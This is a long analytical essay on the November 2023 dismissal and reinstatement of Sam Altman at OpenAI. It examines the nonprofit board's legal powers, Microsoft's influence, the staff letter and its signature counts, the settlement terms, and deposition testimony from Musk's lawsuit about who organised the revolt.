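# The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023: did employees check those in control or strengthen them?

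## Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT family of AI models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and eight years later a nonprofit board still legally controlled it. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days of the dismissal Altman had his job back and most of the directors were gone.

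The episode bears on whether employees can restrain the people who control AI companies. To answer that, one has to know who controlled OpenAI, which depends on whether one looks at the law, the chain of command or the money.

### The legal structure

The founding certificate, reproduced in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the California attorney general, commits the nonprofit's property to charitable and educational purposes and rules out private gain. OpenAI usually states its mission more briefly, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

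Gifts and grants did not bring in enough money for this, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no legal form that could raise such sums while keeping the mission first. It called the new company a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment.

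By November 2023 the chain of companies ran as follows:

1. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, with its board of directors.
2. OpenAI GP LLC, a company that the nonprofit wholly owned and used to manage everything below.
3. A holding company, through which staff and most outside investors held their stakes.
4. OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. The holding company owned the larger part of it and Microsoft the smaller. The operating company that built the models sat underneath.

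In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024), the law scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz traced most of this chain from tax filings and OpenAI's web pages, and put Microsoft's share at 49 per cent. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the same arrangement was still in place in September 2025. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation.

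In an ordinary company, whoever owns most of the shares can elect the directors and, through them, choose the chief executive. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's control of the for-profit business came instead from the right to manage it. Aprill and colleagues inferred from an entry in the nonprofit's tax return that it owned half of the business or less. The UK merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, obtained the contracts. According to its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the agreement in force in 2023 put OpenAI GP LLC in charge of strategy, management and daily operations, while the owners could vote only on the sort of matters that typically protect a financial investor. Investors therefore could not use a shareholder vote to overturn the board's choice of chief executive.

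Investors agreed in writing that the company's duty to the mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to the operating agreement quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring. The agreement also advised investors to think of their money as close to a donation.

OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Under its 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any time, and only those without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Fortune (2023) reported a stricter rule that barred every director from holding a stake. The 2019 version is safer to rely on because it comes from OpenAI itself, though OpenAI may have changed the rule by 2023.

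### The board and its powers

The bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 let the board remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. They also made the directors the nonprofit's only "members", a position a little like that of shareholders, and gave members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. A majority of members could do either by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. On a board of six, four directors could therefore remove the other two without telling them first.

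Altman was both an officer and a director, so both procedures applied to him. The board could act without meeting only if every director consented, including Altman, and a meeting required 48 hours' notice to each director by telephone or electronic message. Four directors could get around these requirements by first using their power as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, then agreeing unanimously, as the whole remaining board, to dismiss the chief executive. This is an inference from the 2016 text, which cannot show which route the directors took.

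That text had probably changed by 2023, since it limits the board to seven and OpenAI listed eight directors in March 2019. But the majority rule seems to have survived. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a secondhand report in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, summarises the analysis of David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who appeared as an expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against Altman. According to Schizer, a simple majority of the nonprofit board could remove the chief executive until October 2025.

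Altman had presented the board's power to fire him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. After his return, Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

No one else inside OpenAI could overrule the directors, but their power to remove the chief executive was subject to law. The radio station WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* therefore went too far in calling that power complete and unchecked. Directors of a charity must act loyally and carefully for its purposes and not for their own benefit, and the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, can enforce these fiduciary duties. Aprill and colleagues thought this a weak constraint in practice because Delaware is "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. They also doubted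 that anyone other than a state attorney general or a present or former director could bring a case, so an employee who thought the board had betrayed the mission probably could not take it to court.

OpenAI's board had six members at the start of November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. Brockman was its president and also chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three members were independent of the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

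OpenAI's board had nine directors at the beginning of 2023. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both venture capitalists, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left during the year, and nobody replaced them. Their departures left six directors and lowered the majority from five votes to four, which the three independent directors could reach with Sutskever. Had Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd stayed, those four would also have needed one of them. Until Sutskever changed sides, the board was split three to three and neither side had a majority, so his change decided the matter.

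Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, was not a director but was the board's first choice to replace Altman. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, was also not on the board but took a leading part in the negotiations over Altman's return.

### Three kinds of control

"Control" can mean at least three things here, and at OpenAI each belonged to someone different.

Legally, the board could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and it had the final say over the whole business through OpenAI GP LLC.

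Altman had day-to-day command. A chief executive hires and promotes people, sets priorities, negotiates with investors and decides much of what outside directors hear. Drawing on public reports, Aprill and colleagues concluded that the directors who dismissed Altman believed his lack of openness was preventing them from overseeing the company. They added that he seemed to have gathered so much power, inside OpenAI and in Silicon Valley, that "he was in charge and not the board". This may well be true, but they wrote it after he had won, and the outcome is a large part of their evidence. It is weaker evidence of who held power on the morning of 17 November, when four directors evidently believed they could dismiss him permanently.

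Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, an undisclosed sum in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, about $13 billion in all. It was also the only supplier of the computing power OpenAI used to train and run its models, and OpenAI had to host all its products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI could not have replaced that computing power in a week, and Fortune (2023) described Microsoft's option of withholding it as a trump card.

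Microsoft's formal rights were weak by comparison. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director of the nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped that right. (The published version of the regulator's decision redacts one other right that Microsoft held.) The board gave Microsoft no notice before it dismissed Altman. Until then, Microsoft's leaders had spoken well of the arrangement. In May 2023 Nadella responded to Musk's claim that Microsoft controlled OpenAI by saying that it had a "noncontrolling interest" in an organisation under a nonprofit board, GeekWire reported. One week before the dismissal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited nonprofit governance as a reason to trust OpenAI over Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Both men had a commercial interest in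 saying this, but the contracts support their account of who formally controlled OpenAI.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority assessed how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI through money and computing power alone. UK merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019. The regulator opened its inquiry in December 2023 because Microsoft's possible role in bringing Altman back suggested that it might have gained de facto control. In March 2025 the regulator decided that Microsoft had only a "high level of material influence". That finding concerns the partnership as it stood in 2025, and the regulator relied in particular on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft may therefore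 have had more control in November 2023.

### What it would mean to check or reinforce a controller

Employees held none of these three kinds of control. They had a financial interest through profit participation units, OpenAI's version of staff equity in 2023, which gave holders a claim on future profits instead of ordinary shares. OpenAI's 2019 terms capped staff returns and gave the mission priority over them.

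*Employee leverage* is the ability of staff to change a decision by threatening to stop working, and it requires no legal right. OpenAI's employees could use it against all three controllers, because the board's authority, Altman's command and Microsoft's investment were all worth much less without the people who built the models.

Employees *check* a controller, whether a person or a body, when they stop or reverse its decision or make it answer for that decision. They *reinforce* a controller when they leave it with more power or with fewer people able to overrule it. Neither word implies approval or disapproval, since staff can check a wise decision or reinforce a leader who deserves it.

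Under these definitions, whether the staff checked or strengthened those in control in November 2023 depends on who is considered the controller. If it is the board, which had final legal authority, a staff threat that forces the directors to reverse a dismissal is a strong check. If it is Altman, who ran the company, the same threat looks like reinforcement, provided it drives out the people who could dismiss him. If it is Microsoft, the answer depends on whether it had more hold over OpenAI at the end of the week than at the start. More than one of these answers can be true, since a single letter can check the board and strengthen the chief executive. The remaining dispute is over which effect was larger and which controller needed more restraint.

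Employees can be seen as having checked those in control, because they forced the board, which had sole legal authority and had given no detailed reasons for firing Sam Altman, to reverse its decision. But they may also have strengthened Altman, if he is seen as the man in control, because they helped remove the only people who could dismiss him.

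## Public documents: the dismissal, the staff letter and the settlement

### The five days

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November 2023 in a statement on OpenAI's website. It explained its decision in one sentence, saying that a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). The directors added that they had lost confidence in him, but gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated.

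Altman lost his board seat as well as his post. Murati became interim chief executive that day, while the directors looked for a permanent one. They also removed Brockman as chair and left him off their list of remaining directors, though they expected him to stay at the company and report to the chief executive.

Brockman resigned the same day instead. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported his resignation and, citing The Information, those of three others, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. The other two were the researchers Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. So at least four people resigned before Microsoft publicly offered anyone from OpenAI a job.

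By Saturday evening, angry investors were campaigning for Altman's return, and Fortune (2023) reported that he might be close to returning. Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives were playing down the charge against him. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Altman had been dismissed over "a breakdown in communication", and ruled out malfeasance or any problem with finances, safety or security. The memo leaked, and Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quoted it. Lightcap was not a director, so the memo is better evidence of what the executives believed, or wanted staff to believe, than of what the board had found.

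The talks went on through Sunday. Altman came to OpenAI's offices and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's pass. Nadella and other investors spent the weekend trying to get him and Brockman rehired, according to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring the two men back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who had long argued for more caution about AI. They also sent staff a memo standing by the dismissal, according to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out*.

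The public learned about these talks mostly from unnamed people and from those who wanted Altman back. The four remaining directors did not answer calls or emails from the Associated Press, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023).

A few hours after the talks failed, Nadella (2023) posted that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, and that he looked forward to working with Shear. The post went up at 7:53 a.m. UTC on Monday 20 November, which was 11:53 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) has the same text but is dated 19 November, so the two dates refer to one announcement.

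Shear (2023) began his tenure by criticising the directors who had just hired him. He wrote that the process around Altman's removal "has been handled very badly" and had damaged trust. He said that within 30 days he would hire an independent investigator to report on it, gather the views of employees, investors and customers, and reform the management team. He also denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

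The staff letter became public before 6 a.m. on Monday, apparently Pacific time, according to VentureBeat, about six hours after Nadella's post. Since the letter mentions the "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary, somebody finished the text overnight, and about 500 people signed it by early morning, unless some of them had signed an earlier draft.

The directors held out that day. On Monday night they were still willing to test whether staff would really quit, according to a Financial Times report republished in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Investors were looking into legal action. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, told staff in a late memo that the two sides would talk again in the morning.

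Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* reproduced the announcement, which named three directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, dates the return to 22 November because it was already Wednesday in Europe. Shear had held the job for about 72 hours. He said he was "deeply pleased by this result", Chloe Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune. Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November, according to Metz (2023) in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*.

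### What the signatories wrote

The letter is short, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed all of it. The signatories addressed it to the board and made two complaints, one about process and one about competence.

The signatories objected to the process by which the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board, which they said had put OpenAI's work at risk. They wrote that the directors had made allegations but had "never provided any written evidence", despite many requests for specific facts. They also accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and of replacing Murati within two days, against the company's interests. They treated this conduct as proof that the directors were incapable of overseeing OpenAI.

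The complaint about process was reasonable. The board's public statement gave employees no facts to weigh, and Shear, the board's own choice, agreed that the directors had handled the removal badly. But the board could have had good grounds for dismissing Altman and still explained itself poorly, and the letter gives readers no way to tell whether it had such grounds.

The most damaging allegation in the letter was that the directors had told the leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories do not identify the speaker or give the context. The remark is defensible as a statement about a charity whose directors had to put the mission before profit, but it was evidently intolerable to people whose work and savings were tied up in the company. If the quotation is accurate, staff and directors disagreed about what the board was there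 to protect, and better communication might not have resolved that.

Most of the narrative concerns dealings between the directors and "the leadership team", meaning the senior executives, who listened to the board's concerns, asked for evidence, proposed that the directors resign and negotiated around the clock. Few of the hundreds of signatories can have seen any of this for themselves, so they were vouching for their managers' account of it.

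The signatories then made three demands:

1. All the current directors should resign.
2. The board should appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". (A lead independent director is an outsider who takes the leading role among a board's outside members.)
3. The board should reinstate Altman and Brockman.

Only the directors could carry out these demands, so the staff needed the cooperation of the people they were calling incompetent. Sutskever signed the demand for his own resignation, having said that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Hurd, one of the two suggested newcomers, was a former director. The signatories demanded Brockman's reinstatement, but he had lost a board seat and then resigned from his job, and they did not specify which he should get back. They also did not specify whether Altman should regain his board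 seat.

The signatories worded their threat to leave in two ways. They first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees. Two sentences later they wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. The first wording commits nobody to resigning, while the second sounds like a promise but gives no date. Nobody resigned by signing, and an employee could have signed, seen the directors refuse, and gone to work at OpenAI the next morning without clearly breaking their word.

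This vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign. It also left the directors to guess how many signers really intended to leave, which may be why they were ready to test the threat. Some signers were blunter in public. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman returned.

The letter's largest omission is any answer to the charge that Altman had not been candid with the board. The signatories wrote that the directors had not supplied evidence, but they did not claim that Altman had been honest. They may have had little choice, since it is hard to rebut an accusation without knowing what it is. Still, the executives had evidently heard something, because the letter describes them listening to the board's "concerns", though it does not include any of them.

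The letter also contains no praise for Altman. Its text supports the reading that the signatories thought these directors unfit and wanted the previous management back. Maginative went further and took the letter as a sign of the goodwill Altman had built up among staff, which may be correct. The signatories did not mention the share sale, in which many of them stood to make money, and they mentioned safety only as one of OpenAI's achievements.

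The staff letter's omissions matter as much as its demands in judging whether employees can restrain those in control. The signatories did not ask for an investigation into the dismissal or the conduct that led to it, a staff representative on the board, or a new way to hold the chief executive to account. They also did not ask to weaken the board's legal power to dismiss him. They wanted to change who held that power, and sought no lasting share of it for themselves.

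### How many people signed

The staff letter gained signatures throughout Monday. The journalist Kara Swisher shared the first copy to circulate, which showed the names of twelve senior employees. She reported that 505 of 700 staff supported the letter, while other early reports gave a figure of nearly 500. Later reports used a more accurate headcount of about 770, which lowers the initial share of supporters from 72 per cent to 66 per cent.

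| Time on 20 November | Signatures | Share of 770 staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 505 | 66% | VentureBeat |
| 11:45 a.m. | More than 650 | 84% | Maginative |
| 2:11 p.m. | More than 700 | 91% | Maginative |
| 6:58 p.m. | More than 737 | 96% | Maginative |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

Maginative did not give a time zone, but its times are probably Eastern, because Engadget also reported more than 700 signatures at 2:33 p.m. Eastern. If so, about 200 people signed in the five hours after the letter became public.

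Final totals range from 738 to more than 750, depending on the account. Reporters took their figures from a list that was still growing, and many articles kept the number that was current when they were filed. Silicon Republic (2023) noted that the published letter also lagged behind, with 599 signatures when about 700 people had signed. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725", which was true but lower than the Financial Times figure for the night before.

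The best figure for the end of Monday is 747 signatures, which the Financial Times got from people with direct knowledge. Nobody appears to have published an audited final list. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee. A company spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter.

The differences between the signature counts affect the overall picture little. Out of about 770 staff, 738 signatures is about 96 per cent, while 747 and 750 are both about 97 per cent. On any of these counts, roughly 20 to 30 people did not sign.

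### The demands and the settlement

OpenAI published the fuller terms on 29 November in messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. The table compares these terms with the demands in the letter.

| Staff demand | Settlement |
|---|---|
| All four directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor joined as chair and Summers as a director; Hurd did not join |
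| Reinstate Altman | Altman returned as chief executive, without a board seat |
| Reinstate Brockman | Brockman returned to help run the company, without a board seat |
| None | An independent review of the events |
| None | A non-voting observer for Microsoft on the board |

Altman and Brockman came back, which was the staff demand that mattered most to the daily running of the company. Staff also got three of the four resignations they wanted and two new outside directors. One of these directors, who became board chair, was among the two people staff had publicly suggested.

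Although Altman returned, the settlement preserved some of the old board's influence. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept a seat on the new three-member board. Altman and Brockman, who had held two of six seats before the crisis, held none. Altman's return also came with an investigation, which Shear had promised but staff had not requested in their letter. Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board after the dismissal, formed the committee overseeing the investigation. On 8 December they announced that they had chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale to conduct it. The review ended in March 2024 with Altman still in his job.

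Calling these terms wins for the departing directors is partly an inference, because the published messages do not record who asked for what. It is based on the terms themselves, each of which gave Altman's side less than the letter had demanded or something it had not sought. Both sides may have wanted the review, since it covered "recent events" in general and could also examine the directors' own conduct.

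Formally, the new board could dismiss Altman more easily than the old one could. None of its three members worked for OpenAI. If a simple majority still sufficed, removing him would take two votes instead of four, so D'Angelo would need to persuade only one colleague.

Formal power is only part of the matter, though. Altman thanked D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley for "working with us to come to this solution", so he had evidently taken part in the negotiations over who would oversee him. The new directors also knew what had happened to the last board that tried to dismiss him. And their arrangement was temporary. OpenAI described the new three-member board as an initial one that would build a larger board, and Taylor (2023) announced on the day Altman formally returned that he intended to step down once this transitional work was over.

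Microsoft, which had no seat on the old board, also gained a little by getting an observer. An observer cannot vote but can normally attend meetings and see papers, which would make a second surprise dismissal less likely. The staff letter contains nothing about a board role for Microsoft, but people familiar with the company's position told Bloomberg on the Monday that it might seek a larger one. They also said Microsoft would accept Altman's return to OpenAI if the directors resigned and governance changed to prevent another such upheaval.

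This overlap makes it hard to say how much of the settlement was the staff's doing. On the day employees called for the directors to resign, Microsoft also wanted the directors out, venture capital firms were considering lawsuits, and some investors were considering writing down their stakes to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board. The directors held out through Monday, when nearly all the signatures were already in, and agreed to terms on Tuesday night. In his message of 29 November, Taylor thanked employees for helping to find a way forward, but a new chair would have thanked them whatever had persuaded the directors to settle.

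### Motives, organisers and an untested threat

The published record is weakest on who organised the letter. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023), then Fortune's editor-in-chief, wrote on the Monday that she understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it. She named neither the firm nor her source, and nothing else published that week confirms the claim. The twelve senior names on the first copy and the detailed account of the executives' negotiations suggest that people near the top were involved early, but do not establish who wrote the text or asked colleagues to sign it. If investors or executives drove the campaign, it was partly a contest between those in control, in which the staff provided the pressure.

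The signatures don't show why people signed, either. Someone who admired Altman, someone who thought the directors reckless, someone worried about the share sale and someone who didn't want to stand out by not signing would all have signed the same letter. Brown wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united, but Makanju's memo late that night described "intense discussions", which Bloomberg understood as an attempt to unify a divided staff.

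These documents also don't show whether the signatories would have left. Altman wrote on 29 November that "we didn't lose a single employee", and he welcomed back Pachocki, Madry and Sidor, who had resigned on the first day. For everyone else, the settlement came before they had to choose. The directors had been prepared to call the threat a bluff but settled without doing so, and the lack of departures is consistent with the staff having meant the threat or not.

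## Testimony and private messages: who organised the revolt

The best evidence on who organised the staff letter comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. Lawyers questioned under oath most of the main figures in Altman's dismissal and return, including Sutskever on 1 October 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. The exhibits included private messages from the weekend of the dismissal.

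The messages show that senior executives helped coordinate the letter and that Altman and Murati discussed when to send it, but not that staff signed unwillingly.

### How far to trust the record

Each side's lawyers asked questions that suited their case. Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to distrust Altman and cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner when cross-examining him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer drew out most of Sutskever's admissions about how little he had checked before accusing Altman.

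The witnesses had interests of their own. Altman was a defendant, and Musk wanted the court to remove him. Toner had lost her board seat in the settlement. Murati and Sutskever had founded competing AI companies. Sutskever also still held a stake in OpenAI and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Their memories had also faded. Sutskever answered many questions by saying he did not remember, including some about who had asked him to do what.

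The text messages are better evidence, because the people writing them did not know how the week would end. But lawyers selected them for a case about OpenAI's charitable purpose and had little reason to find out which employee asked which colleague to sign.

### The board's reasons

On 16 November, the day before the announcement, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). We would expect four signatures if they had first removed Altman and Brockman from the board, as the 2016 bylaws allowed.

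Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause. The pattern related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, she said in testimony quoted by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley's deposition was more specific. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published an exchange in which a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had played a part:

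- Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- his assurance that OpenAI's safety board, which reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4;
- his failure to disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without that review;
- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release;
- his claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board;
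- his claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need a safety review.

The lawyer supplied the descriptions, and McCauley mostly just answered yes. The list is better evidence of what troubled the directors than of what Altman did.

Some of these complaints came from the directors' own experience. Toner said she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

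Toner also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. They found out after D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner and emailed colleagues to ask how it worked. The ownership mattered to them because Altman was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman had already tried to change who sat on the board. In April 2023 he emailed the directors to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, because D'Angelo's company sold access to several firms' language models. Toner thought this didn't count as a conflict under the standard the directors had agreed, which covered only companies training their own advanced models. In her deposition, quoted by Heath, she said Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active overseer.

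Toner's seat was also in question. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Within weeks he voted with her to dismiss Altman. The outside directors may have been defending the board's independence, their own seats or both.

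At trial, Altman rejected the accusation of dishonesty. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, and he partly blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings", according to a CNN report carried by Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. His denial concerns his intentions and is compatible with the directors having received incomplete or false information from him, which was the part of the problem that stopped them from overseeing the company.

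### Sutskever's memo

A 52-page memo by Sutskever contained much of the written case against Altman. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been discussing Altman with the three outside directors, and that one or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

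Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He agreed that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had such a majority after the departures of 2023.

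The memo was weakly sourced. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had also told him that Altman lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. According to the memo, Murati had heard this from Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask him about it. He also did not ask Brockman about Murati's claim concerning Brockman's exit from an earlier employer. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other employees, but did not know whether they had.

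"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," Sutskever said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but no facts that changed his view of the safety-review episode.

These admissions weaken the memo more than the board's whole case. The directors did not need Sutskever to tell them about the startup fund, the attempt to remove D'Angelo or the surprise release of ChatGPT. Murati also later supported part of the memo under oath. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo incident on McCauley's list. Murati was describing her own conversation with Altman, whereas Sutskever had heard about the incident secondhand.

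Like Sutskever, Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, recorded such accusations in writing. In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on memos by several OpenAI staff, including Amodei. They described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei is a competitor, but his notes make it harder to trace every accusation back to Murati.

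In his deposition, Sutskever also called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had been thinking about the dismissal for a year, so he presumably meant the final stage, when the directors could have checked his claims and worked out what to tell the staff. At trial he added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

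### Murati on both sides

Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, replaced him when the board fired him, and was then the first signatory of the letter demanding his return.

Murati's complaints went back to at least September 2022. In a document from that month, which she apparently gave to Altman, she wrote that "constant panic" around projects and people was producing "chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, because she kept hearing them from others. In her deposition she said he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially advanced the board's own concerns.

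After the directors dismissed Altman, Murati gave them little help. She pressed them to justify the decision more fully. According to Toner, Murati said she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. On Sunday, when the directors issued their statement standing by the dismissal, Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on it. By then she and Altman had both written as if she had rehired him, and she told him that D'Angelo knew.

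Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". She said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and had failed to see that her own support could have made the decision legitimate.

Murati's explanation was that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also said that the directors had not followed a process people could trust or been open about their reasons. She stood by her criticisms of Altman, but described them as "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to "lead with clarity" and stop undermining her. She said she had never wanted anyone else as chief executive. Robertson and colleagues reported her saying that the problems with him continued after he came back.

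This position is coherent. Sutskever gave the directors evidence because he wanted Altman dismissed, but Murati may have done so because she wanted Altman to change, without expecting the directors to dismiss him. Toner's criticism also assumes that Murati owed the board her support, which is doubtful if she thought its decision would wreck the company.

Murati's silence towards her colleagues is harder to defend. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to Altman's dismissal. Murati could have told them that the board's concerns had substance and still argued for his return.

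### Altman and the timing of the letter

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in the 14 hours from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman was negotiating hard. He told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", which he and Nadella had turned down, and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". He asked whether things were going well or badly, because "satya and others" were anxious. "Directionally very bad," Murati replied. He asked to join her meeting with the directors, but they did not want him there. He offered to "just walk away if that helps", and wondered whether the directors were preparing lawsuits against him.

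In the same exchange, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want Altman in charge of AGI.

This exchange is the strongest evidence that the letter was not purely a staff initiative. Altman, whose reinstatement the letter demanded, knew about it beforehand and was discussing with Murati, the interim chief executive, when to use it. The exchange does not show that Altman wrote the letter, proposed it or asked anyone to sign. He could have heard about an existing staff letter and wanted to use it well. Murati's answer is also evidence against a confident plan from the top, since she thought the threat would fail.

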